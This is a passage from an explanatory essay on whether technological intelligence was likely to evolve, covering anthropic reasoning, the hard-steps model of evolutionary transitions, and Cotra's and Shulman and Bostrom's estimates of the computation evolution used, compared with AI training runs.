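| Several large-brained lineages | 25 million years | 8% | 78% | 95% |

If technological species arise at a rate of one per 100 million years, the wait for the first one seems almost impossibly long when counted from an early date, but unremarkable when counted from a late one. The result therefore depends mainly on the assumed date at which technology first became a realistic possibility.

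Defenders have to choose their starting date carefully, because the wait for a technological species will look short if they count from a late enough point, such as the first hominins. The rise of large-brained lineages is a more reasonable starting point because several arose separately, on land and in the sea, so the date does not depend only on our own ancestry. But this choice still assumes that a large brain is the main requirement. If a technological species also needs hands and a life on land, dolphins and crows should not count, and the important question becomes how often evolution produces animals with all three traits.

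Even if clever animals appeared late, the time it took for them to evolve still counts. If Earth is typical, a planet with animals might need 500 million years to produce clever ones and perhaps another 100 million to produce technology. The inevitability thesis is compatible with a delay that long if the planet stays habitable, but its defenders would have to give up the idea that technology follows quickly once animals exist.

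## What our own existence, and its late date, can show

We study Earth because we evolved here, so we were certain to find that a technological species had appeared. The waiting times above are calculated as if Earth had been picked in advance. This leaves out an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only situations containing observers can be observed. The effect limits what we can learn from our existence. The date we appeared may be more informative, and the physicist Brandon Carter used it to argue that beings like us are extremely rare.

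### Two scenarios with the same view from inside

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) compares two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, simple nervous systems can improve in small steps to human-level intelligence, and this happens on most planets with life. In Hard Intelligence, there is no such smooth path, and human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life.

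In both scenarios, every civilization that looks into its own past finds that evolution succeeded on its planet, so we would see a success here whichever scenario is true. Similarly, someone who interviews only lottery winners can't work out the odds of winning from the fact that they all won.

Philosophers have two leading proposals for how to correct for this, and they give very different answers. The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) holds that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, the group you count yourself as part of, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that, because you exist, you should favour hypotheses on which many observers exist over those on which few do, other things being equal.

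Shulman and Bostrom explain the difference with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room. You know all this, and you find that your room is one of the first ten.

- With SSA alone, you start by thinking heads and tails equally likely. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms. After tails, only 1% of people are. Your room number therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, a probability of 100/101, or about 99%.
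- With SIA added, you start by thinking tails 100 times as likely, because it creates 100 times as many people. The room number then favours heads by the same factor, so you end up thinking the two equally likely.

If we apply SSA to evolution and take evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, our existence favours neither scenario, since all such beings live on planets where evolution succeeded. Under SIA, by contrast, if we start by considering the two scenarios equally likely, Non-hard Intelligence becomes 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as Hard Intelligence, because it produces that many times more observers like us. Even if all the other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false.

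Other things being equal, though, SIA favours intelligence that evolves fairly reliably but slowly, rather than as easily as possible. If intelligence usually appeared within a few million years, few civilizations would find, as we do, that their planet took about 4.5 billion years to produce them.

The standard objection to SIA is that it settles a question about biology with almost no biological evidence. Similarly, in cosmology, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must, under SIA, become certain that we live in one. Some defenders of SIA accept this result, but most people would want a conclusion about the size of the universe to depend more on astronomical evidence.

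A newer proposal, from Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, avoids this. They multiply the probability that a person with a particular set of memories exists somewhere by the probability that she would be the one selected from all observers. A larger population raises the first probability and lowers the second in proportion, so the two effects cancel, leaving the probability that at least one observer exists anywhere.

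If there are a million suitable planets, our existence is evidence that the chance of human-level intelligence evolving on any one of them is not far below one in a million. But it hardly helps us choose between one in a thousand and near certainty, because observers would almost certainly exist somewhere in either case. This middle position seems sensible, and it gives very little support to the inevitability thesis, which requires such intelligence to be likely on each planet with animals.

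Others think our existence is more informative. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) adopts an objection that Whitmire made about the origin of life. Carter reasoned that we were certain to find life on Earth whether life starts easily or not, so finding it favours neither view. Whitmire replies that evidence we already have can still support a theory, and that we should ask how probable life on Earth was before it began. On that approach, life on Earth does favour an easy origin, and the same reasoning would apply to intelligence. The objection does not remove the bias, however, because we chose Earth on the grounds that life had already arisen here. Whitmire's approach would be right if someone had chosen Earth before life began and then seen it arise.

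### Traits that our ancestors did not need

If we use SSA, we should expect our planet's past to include everything that human-level intelligence requires, however improbable it was. Examples are life, complex cells and nervous systems. But this selection bias does not extend to traits that observers don't need.

Shulman and Bostrom use echolocation as an example. Suppose we think it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers. Humans did not need bats or dolphins in order to evolve, so Earth is a fair sample in this respect. Finding echolocation here therefore makes the higher figure 100 times as likely as the lower one.

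The calculation works only if we choose the trait before looking at which traits evolved. People think of echolocation because bats have it. If thousands of possible traits each evolve on 1% of planets, every planet will have some of them, and its inhabitants may conclude that those traits are common everywhere. This problem affects complex cognition less, because we would have a reason to ask about it whichever animals had it.

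Octopuses, crows and elephants all evolved complex cognition outside our ancestry. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that once early nervous systems existed, brains of this kind were probably not exceedingly hard to evolve. In slides for a talk, Shulman listed the possibilities that remain:

- Human-level intelligence is also fairly easy to evolve.
- A hard step separates humans from animals such as chimpanzees, crows and octopuses.
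- The last common ancestor of all these animals happened to have a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend.

Only the first possibility fully supports the inevitability thesis. The third is another form of Lineweaver's objection about shared inheritance, which matters more for other planets than for Earth. Shulman and Bostrom also warn that a crow's brain might solve similar problems in a way that could not develop into anything like a human mind.

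### Carter's argument from the date

In 1983 Carter tried to get around the lack of other examples by asking why we appeared when we did. He compared three periods. One was the time that intelligence actually took to evolve on Earth, which he rounded to 5 billion years. Another was the roughly 10 billion years for which the Sun burns steadily, which he treated as the time available. The last was the average time that evolution would need to produce intelligent observers if a planet stayed habitable for ever, which nobody knows. He reasoned as follows:

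1. Biology determines the average time that evolution needs, and physics determines how long a star lasts. These processes have nothing directly to do with each other, so it would be a coincidence if the two times were similar. One is probably much longer than the other.
2. If evolution needed far less time than the Sun provides, intelligence should have appeared when Earth was young. It didn't, and Carter found it "hard to think of any particular reason" for a long delay.
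3. So evolution probably needs far more time, on average, than the Sun provides.
4. Most planets will then never produce observers. The few that do must succeed before their star fails them, and their observers are likely to find that much of the available time has already gone, as we do.

The argument allows for the selection effect, because it doesn't treat our existence as evidence that intelligence evolves easily. But it depends on the claim that nothing delayed us, and it works only if we reject the self-indication assumption (SIA), which would count heavily against any view on which observers are so rare.

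Carter suggested that most of the improbability came from a few hard steps. A hard step is an evolutionary change that is needed for human-like observers and has an expected waiting time longer than the planet stays habitable. His candidates were the origin of the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) returns to this pair, with symbolic language as the later step.

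### Picking locks

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson illustrated why improbable steps can look ordinary afterwards. Suppose someone has to pick five locks by trying combinations at random. The locks have from one to five ten-number dials, so on average they take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open. But the person has only one hour to open all five, and we hear only about people who succeed.

In Hanson's example of a success, the five times were about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two shortest probably belong to the two easiest locks. The other three times are nearly the same, although one of those locks is 100 times as hard as another. Even if a lock took a million years to open on average, people who succeeded would typically have opened it in 0.2 or 0.3 hours.

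This happens because a very hard lock has almost the same tiny chance of opening in each minute of the hour. If we know that it opened within the hour, it could have opened in any of those minutes with roughly equal probability. The order of the locks then spreads them out. A successful history with *n* hard steps is like a line with *n* points scattered on it at random. The points divide the line into *n* + 1 gaps, all with the same average length, so on average the last point is one gap from the end:

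expected date of the last hard step = habitable period × *n* / (*n* + 1).

The time left after the last step is therefore a clue to how many hard steps there were, but not to how hard they were.

### How many hard steps?

With Carter's figure of 10 billion years for the habitable period, humans arrived a little before the halfway point, which fits one hard step. But later studies suggest that the slowly brightening Sun will make Earth uninhabitable for complex life in roughly another billion years. If the habitable period is 5.7 billion years, we arrived about 0.8 of the way through it, which fits four hard steps, since *n* / (*n* + 1) = 0.8 when *n* = 4.

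However, a single date is weak evidence for any particular number of hard steps. If all *n* hard steps occur within the period, the chance that the last one occurs within the first fraction *x* of it is *x*ⁿ. The last column of the table shows how well each number of steps fits an arrival 0.8 of the way through the period, relative to a value of 1 for one step.

| Hard steps | Expected date of the last one, as a fraction of the period | Chance of arriving by 0.8 | Fit to an arrival at 0.8 |
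|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 80% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 41% | 2.0 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 21% | 1.8 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 7% | 1.0 |

Four steps fit only about twice as well as one step or twelve. In a letter to the magazine Inference, Hanson wrote that Earth's history is roughly consistent with about two to ten steps. All these numbers also depend on the assumption that hard steps exist, which a good fit cannot prove.

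The simple model has another weakness, which is that it lets each step begin as soon as the one before it is complete. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, points out that Earth often had to change first. Bacteria evolved the kind of photosynthesis that releases oxygen about half a billion years before oxygen built up in the air. After complex cells appeared, at least another billion years passed before the upheavals in climate and life that preceded large animals. Watson adds these delays to the formula. If they total Δ, the expected date of the last step is

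(*n* × habitable period + Δ) / (*n* + 1).

If delays take up 1.5 billion years of a habitable period of 5.7 billion years, humans would be expected to appear after 4.3 billion years with two hard steps and after 4.65 billion with three. They appeared after about 4.56 billion, so the best fit is between two and three steps. Watson suggests that the steps were oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells and humans.

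The number of hard steps is therefore sensitive to how long conditions on the planet delayed evolution. By the same formula, 3.4 billion years of delays would leave just one hard step, and if delays took up nearly all of the 4.56 billion years, no hard steps would be needed.

### How rare would intelligence be?

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) fixed the number of steps and used the fossil dates to estimate how long each would take on average. Their main candidates for these steps were the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence.

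They assumed that each transition has a constant chance of happening per unit of time once the previous one is complete. To correct for the selection effect, they divided the probability of the observed dates by the probability that all the transitions would finish while Earth was habitable. As the average waiting times become extremely long, both probabilities shrink nearly in proportion, so their ratio levels off. The fossil dates can therefore rule out very short average waits, but they fit an average of a trillion years about as well as an average of a trillion trillion.

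The result then depends on which waiting times seemed plausible beforehand. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used a log-uniform prior, which gives equal weight to every tenfold range, so an average wait of 1 to 10 million years starts out as likely as one of 1 to 10 trillion years. For each transition, the prior covered average waits from about five minutes to 10¹⁹ years. The table shows the probability they finally gave to waiting times short enough for Earth to have had a reasonable chance of producing intelligence.

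| Transitions included | Weight on a chance above 1%, before the dates | Weight on a chance above 1%, after the dates | Weight on a chance above 1 in 10¹², after the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 25% |
| Life, complex cells, intelligence | 27% | 0.2% | 6% |
| Life, complex cells, sex, intelligence | 18% | 0.03% | 1.4% |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that intelligent life is exceptionally rare if it requires similar transitions elsewhere, and that we may be the only civilization in the observable universe.

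In the three-transition model, the dates cut the probability that intelligence had a better than 1% chance from 27% to 0.2%. They do this by ruling out short waits, while the weight on astronomically long waits comes from the prior. The upper limit on each average wait would have to fall to about 40 billion years before the model gave even a 10% probability to intelligence having a better than 10% chance. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think so low a limit is unrealistic, because a transition might need a rare combination of parts. Language, for example, might have required several genetic variants that were useless separately. That is possible, but biologists who think selection favoured language at every stage would give such long waits little weight, and the fossil dates can't show that they are wrong.

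Finding earlier fossils would not change the conclusion much. Donoghue and colleagues describe microfossils from northern Australia that may be complex cells, hundreds of millions of years older than the previous record. In this model, even complex cells from 3 billion years ago would fit an average wait of more than 1,000 billion years. Evidence that complex cells arose a second time, independently, would make far more difference, because observers need only one origin to exist. Adopting the self-indication assumption (SIA) would also overturn the result.

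All of these transitions except intelligence came before animals, so they do not bear on the inevitability thesis. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried a version that comes closer to testing it. They assumed that land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen was high enough, about 800 million years ago, and that intelligence could not evolve until land vertebrates appeared, about 340 million years ago. This made short waiting times much more plausible, but over 60% of the probability stayed on waits so long that intelligence would have less than one chance in 10¹² of evolving. With two transitions and no dates, the standard prior already puts 34% on such waits, so a good part of the 60% figure comes from an assumption about biology.

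### Did Earth set the schedule?

Mills and colleagues reject Carter's claim that nothing would have delayed us. They propose that there were no hard steps and that each major transition happened fairly soon, by geological standards, after the environment allowed it.

Their main example is oxygen. For roughly the first half of Earth's history, the air contained almost none, which probably ruled out complex cells and animals. Judging from the highest permanent settlements, humans need at least about 53 to 59% of today's oxygen to live long-term. Earth's air has reliably exceeded that level only for the last 400 million years or so, about 9% of the planet's history. On this view, humans evolved late because Earth became suitable for them only recently.

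This answers Carter's second step well and also weakens the first. If the build-up of oxygen and the slow cooling of the planet's interior determined the delay, we would expect it to last billions of years rather than a completely unknown length of time. Its similarity to the Sun's useful lifetime is then not very surprising.

Oxygen does not explain everything, though. By some estimates, there was enough oxygen for animals hundreds of millions of years before the first animal fossils. The explanation also works only if the environmental changes were themselves likely. Mills and colleagues argue that once photosynthesis was producing oxygen, it was bound to build up eventually. They accept that if this is wrong, a version of the hard-steps model survives, with improbable geological events in place of improbable biological ones. They claim to have offered a testable alternative to the older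 model, not to have falsified it.

Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* on Overcoming Bias. He distinguishes steps that require a continuing search for a rare solution from those that take a fixed time or have to wait for the right conditions. He grants that any one of the known transitions might have had to wait for the right conditions. But he thinks Mills and colleagues fail to explain why the intervals between transitions are similar to one another and to the time Earth has left. He thinks this would be a remarkable coincidence if there were no hard steps.

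Mills and colleagues agree that the candidates look evenly spaced. The four intervals between life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two to three times the shortest. But hard steps would usually be less evenly spaced than this. In the model, the intervals are equal only on average, and random variation makes them uneven in any one history. The chance that the longest of four such intervals is no more than three times the shortest is only 10%. The list is also not a neutral sample, because researchers have used even spacing as a criterion for choosing candidates. Watson, for instance, rules out clusters of early transitions partly on these grounds. The spacing is therefore weak evidence for hard steps.

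Watson accepts that the alternative is defensible but prefers the hard-steps model, partly because it explains why we see no sign of other civilizations. Mills and colleagues note that most people who search for such signs are not puzzled that they have found none, because they have examined so little of the sky and in so few ways.

Watson also still counts human origins as an unlikely step, because there "seems no fundamental reason" why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. This is the strongest part of his reply, since oxygen levels can't explain the delay over the last 400 million years. But it shows only that technology was slow to evolve, not that it was a hard step in the model's sense, because a change that takes 500 million years on average would probably happen before Earth becomes uninhabitable. And if only large-brained animals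 could have taken the step, most of those 500 million years don't count toward the delay.

Recent papers have not settled the matter. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) repeats the warning that even life's early start may reflect a selection effect rather than show that life begins easily. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) cites the criticism by Mills and colleagues while arguing for models with as few assumptions as possible.

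### What telescopes could show

The two views lead to different predictions about planets around other stars. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step, astronomers may find planets with simple life and air like that of the early Earth, but almost none with oxygen-rich air produced by life. If life itself is rare, they will find neither. If Mills and colleagues are right, many Earth-like planets will have life, and the older ones will tend to have more oxygen. Signs of technology should also be common on planets that are old enough.

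Oxygen alone would not be conclusive, because it can also form without life. Watson therefore recommends looking for methane as well. The two gases react and remove each other, so finding them together would suggest that living things keep replacing both.

Red dwarfs, which are small, dim and very common stars, provide another test. The chance of completing *n* hard steps rises with the *n*th power of the time available, so life has a much better chance of completing them around longer-lived stars. A typical red dwarf lasts about a trillion years. If its planets were as suitable as Earth, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that life on them would be between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰ times as likely to complete the steps. Because we orbit a different kind of star, they predict that something makes red dwarf planets at least 10,000 times less suitable for complex life. The prediction assumes that we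 are typical of observers over the whole lifetime of these stars, most of which is still to come, so people who doubt that assumption need not accept it.

Finding a planet with plenty of oxygen would count against Watson's model but do little to confirm the inevitability thesis. It would show that photosynthesis evolves more easily than he thinks, but not how often animals go on to develop technology, which only evidence of technology could test directly.

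### Hard steps since the first animals

We can apply the same method to the period that the inevitability thesis covers. If animals were already diverse 500 million years ago and Earth has about 1.14 billion habitable years left, we arrived about 30% of the way through the time available to animals. If one hard step lay between early animals and technology, and it happened while Earth was habitable, the chance that it happened by now is about 30%. For two steps the chance is 9%, and for three about 3%. Several hard steps since the first animals are therefore unlikely, but one is quite possible.

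The date is also compatible with there being no hard steps, since an average wait of 500 million years fits it slightly better than a hard step does. So we can't tell from our arrival date alone whether the thesis is true.

The model can also miss some kinds of bad luck. Shulman and Bostrom describe a planet where nervous systems evolve quickly, but the first kind to appear takes over and can never develop into anything like a human brain. Hanson calls this kind of step "try-once" because the planet gets only one chance at it. Such dead ends could make technological species very rare without changing the dates on the planets that succeed.

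The method gives a firmer result for the last 6 million years, since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Suppose there were four hard steps and the last one happened recently in our lineage. The other three should be scattered over the preceding 4.56 billion years, so each had about a 0.13% chance of falling in the last 6 million, and the chance that any of them did is about 0.4%. Shulman and Bostrom therefore infer, with high confidence, that at most one hard step has occurred since the split.

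This counts against explanations in which hominins made several extremely improbable breakthroughs one after another, but not against explanations with a single breakthrough, such as the start of language or cumulative culture. The model sets no limit on how improbable that one breakthrough could have been.

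## Does the evolutionary record show that human-level AI is easy to reach?

If blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers who know what they are looking for should be able to produce it too. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued along these lines in 1976, comparing the problem to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. In a passage that Shulman and Bostrom quote, he wrote that the evolved examples of intelligence justify "great confidence" that people will soon match them. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued more formally that evolution produced human intelligence by a mechanical process, and that if evolution can do that, we can probably produce human-level AI before long.

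An evolved example proves that something is possible, but not that it is easy. Flight evolved about four times, and human-level technological intelligence only once. A single success is compatible with a process that almost always fails. We would see that success however unlikely it was, because we would not be here to observe it otherwise (an observation selection effect).

Shulman and Bostrom rebuilt the argument in 2012 to bring this assumption into the open. They call human intelligence "non-hard" for evolution if producing it did not take extraordinary luck. Their argument from problem difficulty then runs as follows:

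1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, producing it was non-hard for evolution.
3. If it was non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

Their argument from evolutionary algorithms has the same first two premises but relies on computing power instead of ingenuity. An evolutionary algorithm is a program that makes random variants of a candidate solution, tests them, and makes further variants of the best ones. If computers soon become fast enough to repeat all of evolution's relevant trial and error within a few years, engineers could get a human-level mind without understanding how it works.

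Shulman and Bostrom grant the fourth premise but point out that the third needs its own evidence. It requires believing that engineers are good at finding clever solutions, and nothing in the fossil record supports that belief. Someone optimistic enough about engineers doesn't need the evolutionary argument, because engineers that capable could solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution to solve.

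### Where the biology matters

The second premise is close to the inevitability thesis. It doesn't have to cover the whole history of life, because engineers can run computers on electricity and don't have to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell. If life or complex cells took enormous luck, that is little evidence about how hard AI is to build. The relevant period probably begins with the first nervous systems, less than a billion years ago, which is roughly the period the inevitability thesis covers.

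Complex cognition evolved separately in crows, elephants and octopuses, which suggests that it was not very hard to evolve once animals had nervous systems. But all these animals inherited their nervous systems from a common ancestor, so the neuron itself may have been very hard to evolve. Computer models of single neurons already predict their behavior quite well, though Shulman and Bostrom allow that the models may miss something important.

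The disagreement is sharpest over the last step, from clever animals to people. The second premise holds if Mussini is right that this step just continued earlier trends, but fails if it took a rare breakthrough. Rerunning evolution would then take much more computation. If only one in a million planets with animals ever produced a technological species, a programmer who simulated such planets one after another would need about a million of them, on average, to get one success.

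The reason high intelligence is rare also matters. If selection rarely favours it because large brains need too much food and take too long to grow, engineers can ignore the problem. They can also ignore most of Wilson's preconditions, since a computer program needs neither hands nor fire. But if the difficulty lies in the design of the mind, such as a way of learning that can support language, engineers may run into it too. Mayr's count of lineages doesn't show which explanation is right, so it is weak evidence about AI even if it is good evidence against the inevitability thesis.

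Even if evolution needed extraordinary luck to produce human-level intelligence, that would not show that AI is hard to build. People have made wheels for thousands of years, though no animal has evolved them.

### How much computation evolution used

To judge whether anyone could rerun evolution on a computer, Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing it would take to simulate every nervous system that has existed. They started with insects. About 10¹⁹ are alive at any time, and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, there are 10²⁴ insect neurons in the world. They multiplied this by ten to allow for all other animals, to get 10²⁵ neurons. The estimate is deliberately high, since most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons.

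They then multiplied by the computation needed to simulate one neuron, which depends on how detailed the simulation is. Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. Finally, they assumed the computer would simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, so it would have to run a billion times faster than life did. The table shows these steps.

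| Type of neuron model | Operations per second for one neuron | Operations per second for 10²⁵ neurons, a billion times faster than life | Total operations over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract models of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Realistic neuron with many separate parts | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

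Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end should be 10³⁴, a thousand times higher. To get 10³¹, simulating a neuron would have to take only about one operation every 17 minutes, far fewer than in any of the models they describe.

The correction strengthens their conclusion that even a century of progress at the rate of the time would not be enough. When they wrote, the fastest computer, Japan's K computer, performed 10¹⁶ operations per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster about every 6.7 years. At that rate, it would take almost exactly a century to get from the K computer to their printed lower figure, about 120 years to reach the corrected figure, and nearly 190 to reach the upper one.

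These figures leave out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings. Shulman and Bostrom think this could be small, because engineers could test for abstract reasoning in a simple artificial world instead of copying nature. If the world had to be realistic, as a sceptic might insist, simulating it would take far more computation, and an exact physical copy of nature would be infeasible.

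### Cotra's evolution anchor

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made a similar estimate to help predict when transformative AI (TAI) might arrive. She defined TAI as AI powerful enough to raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to roughly 30%. She compared the computation needed to train such a system with several biological quantities, which she called anchors. The evolution anchor is all the computation that animals' nervous systems have performed since the first neurons evolved.

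She took the typical ancestor to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm, rather than an insect. She assumed that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time and that each performed about 10,000 operations per second, for a total of 10²⁵ operations per second. Animals with neurons have existed for some 600 million years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, so the total over evolution is about 10⁴¹ operations.

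This is close to the 3 × 10⁴¹ at the bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range, but the agreement means less than it seems to because the two estimates count operations differently. Cotra assumed about one operation per second for each connection between neurons, while the bottom of their range is based on one per second for each neuron. Using the table's very simple neuron model instead would raise that total a thousandfold.

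Cotra thought AI would probably need less computation than the evolution anchor implies. Given the methods of 2020, she put 80% on one of her lower anchors being right, 10% on the evolution anchor, and 10% on AI needing even more. Her lowest anchor was the computation a brain performs in a human lifetime. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, the total is about 10²⁴ by the age of 32. She thought AI would probably need at least a thousand times that and gave this anchor only 5%, partly because companies could already have afforded such training if it worked.

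*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2024) collects other people's criticisms of the estimate. Several concern the environment, which Cotra left out. Nuño Sempere allows about 10²⁸ to 10³⁰ operations for simulating it, which is too few to affect the total. Another critic wanted to simulate the whole Earth down to its molecules, which would take 10⁶⁰ operations. These figures differ because the critics disagree about what an evolving mind needs to experience, and counting neurons can't resolve that disagreement.

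Ege Erdil pointed out that evolution on Earth may have been lucky. If human-level intelligence evolves on only a small fraction of planets like ours, evolving it reliably would take more computation than the one success we know about. Erdil's correction for this raises the estimate by a factor of up to a million, to a maximum of 10⁴⁷, which is the computation needed for the million simulated planets in the example above. The correction is the clearest case of the biological dispute affecting a forecast about AI.

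Ahuja and Schmidt also proposed an upper limit of about 2 × 10⁴⁰ operations, based on the energy Earth receives from the Sun and the rate at which a human body turns energy into computation. The estimate comes from an unfinished draft and is hard to reproduce. Earth has received about 3 × 10³³ joules of sunlight over the past 600 million years. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second on 20 watts could perform more than 10⁴⁷ operations with that energy. Energy alone therefore doesn't seem to rule out Cotra's figure.

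### Comparison with real training runs

Shulman and Bostrom gave the computer speed needed to finish the simulation in one year, while Cotra gave the total number of operations. The total is the right figure to compare with training runs because it doesn't depend on how long the simulation takes. Running it over ten years instead of one would require a computer only a tenth as fast, but the same number of operations.

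According to the research institute Epoch AI, the largest known training run was for xAI's Grok 4. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and cost an estimated $490 million. Companies rarely publish such figures, so there may have been larger runs. More computation does not always make a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that testers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller rivals, and that some people suspect it lacked improvements in method that other companies had made.

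Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year each took under 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer (reported in Chinese in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). He said these included some models that advanced the state of the art. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov replied there that the largest Claude models could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

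| | Total operations |
|---|---|
| A human brain up to the age of 32, by Cotra's estimate | 10²⁴ |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | under 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Evolution since the first neurons, by Cotra's estimate | 10⁴¹ |
| Evolution, from Shulman and Bostrom's inputs | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Cotra's estimate implies that evolution performed 200 trillion times as many operations as Grok 4's training run. It also implies that all the nervous systems on Earth together would have matched that run in 50 seconds. Epoch AI finds that the training runs of leading language models have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, they would reach 10⁴¹ operations in about 20 years. But at Grok 4's price per operation, a run of that size would cost about 10²³ dollars, so the trend could continue that far only if computing became many orders of magnitude cheaper.

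Cotra's figure was for the methods of 2020, so the comparison is slightly unfair. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reports an estimate by Epoch AI that better methods have made training about three times as efficient each year. Cotra had expected about 30% a year, and Alexander considers this gap the main reason her forecast, centred on the 2050s, now looks too late. Six years of threefold improvement would make 10²⁶ operations in 2026 equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ in 2020, which is still less than a trillionth of the evolution anchor.

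### Why evolution is a poor guide to the cost

Evolution selected for leaving more offspring, not for intelligence, and Shulman and Bostrom list many ways in which this wasted effort from an AI engineer's point of view. Much of the selection acted on unrelated traits, such as immune defences against evolving parasites. Where most animals die young, the ability to learn is less useful, so improvements to it spread slowly. Harmful mutations kept recurring even after they had killed many animals. Lineages also got stuck with designs that no small change could improve, whereas an engineer might have noticed the problem and started again.

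Cotra adds that populations were far larger than an efficient search would need. The number of nematodes depends on how many the soil and sea can feed, not on how many trials it takes to improve a brain. Each trial's result was also unreliable, since a clever animal could still starve in a drought. An engineer can test directly for the ability they want, starting with easy problems and gradually making them harder.

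Modern AI also learns by a different method from genetic algorithms. A neural network contains a huge number of adjustable values. During training, a program measures the network's error on some examples and calculates, for every value, whether raising or lowering it would reduce that error. It then adjusts them all slightly and repeats this with new examples. Each trial in evolution provides much less information. An animal leaves some number of offspring, and that single number reflects the combined effect of all its genes, along with a good deal of luck.

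Nobody knew in advance how much computation all this would save. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. If we start from 3 × 10⁴¹ operations, saving 5 orders of magnitude leaves a task billions of times larger than any known training run, while saving 25 leaves one that the K computer could finish in about three seconds. An estimate that uncertain could not have shown when AI would arrive, and Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the argument from evolutionary algorithms could succeed.

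The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected biological anchors more generally. According to Alexander's earlier post, *Biological Anchors* (2022), Yudkowsky saw no reason why AI should take about as much computation as evolution did, since the two processes have so little in common. Aircraft, similarly, don't fly by flapping their wings. When he did suggest a biological comparison, he placed the computation needed for training somewhere between the amounts used by evolution and by a human childhood. On Cotra's figures, that means between 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹ operations, too wide a range to be much use for forecasting.

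Cotra had already noticed a sign that the evolution anchor was far too high. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, took about 10²³ operations to train, less than a second's worth of evolution. If engineers were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like animals.

### What AI's progress says about evolution

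By December 2026, AI systems had matched or passed people at many kinds of demanding mental work, and the computation used in the known training runs was within a factor of about 500 of Cotra's figure for a single human lifetime. Those who expected engineers to do much better than evolution were right. Moravec and Chalmers were also right that human-level abilities were within reach of machines, even if one thinks some important abilities are still missing.

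Even if intelligence took engineers little computation, it does not follow that evolution should have found it easily, or that the inevitability thesis is right. That inference would require the converse of the third premise in the argument from problem difficulty. The premise is that if intelligence was non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers. This can be true while the converse is false, as the example of the wheel shows.

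The engineers also chose the goal. They wanted machines that could reason, write and solve problems, and they spent billions of dollars on whatever brought them closer. Dog breeders turned wolves into dachshunds by choosing which animals to breed, but that doesn't show that wild wolves were on their way to becoming dachshunds. The inevitability thesis is about evolution with nobody choosing, where each increase in brain size has to help animals get enough food to support it and leave more offspring.

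A bigger problem is that the models learned from people. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two stages of training at Anthropic. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of writing, and it is usually measured by how well it can compress the information in text. Picking up some of the reasoning that went into a proof or a repair manual helps the model predict the next line or step. The second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for doing well at tasks such as solving science problems and writing code.

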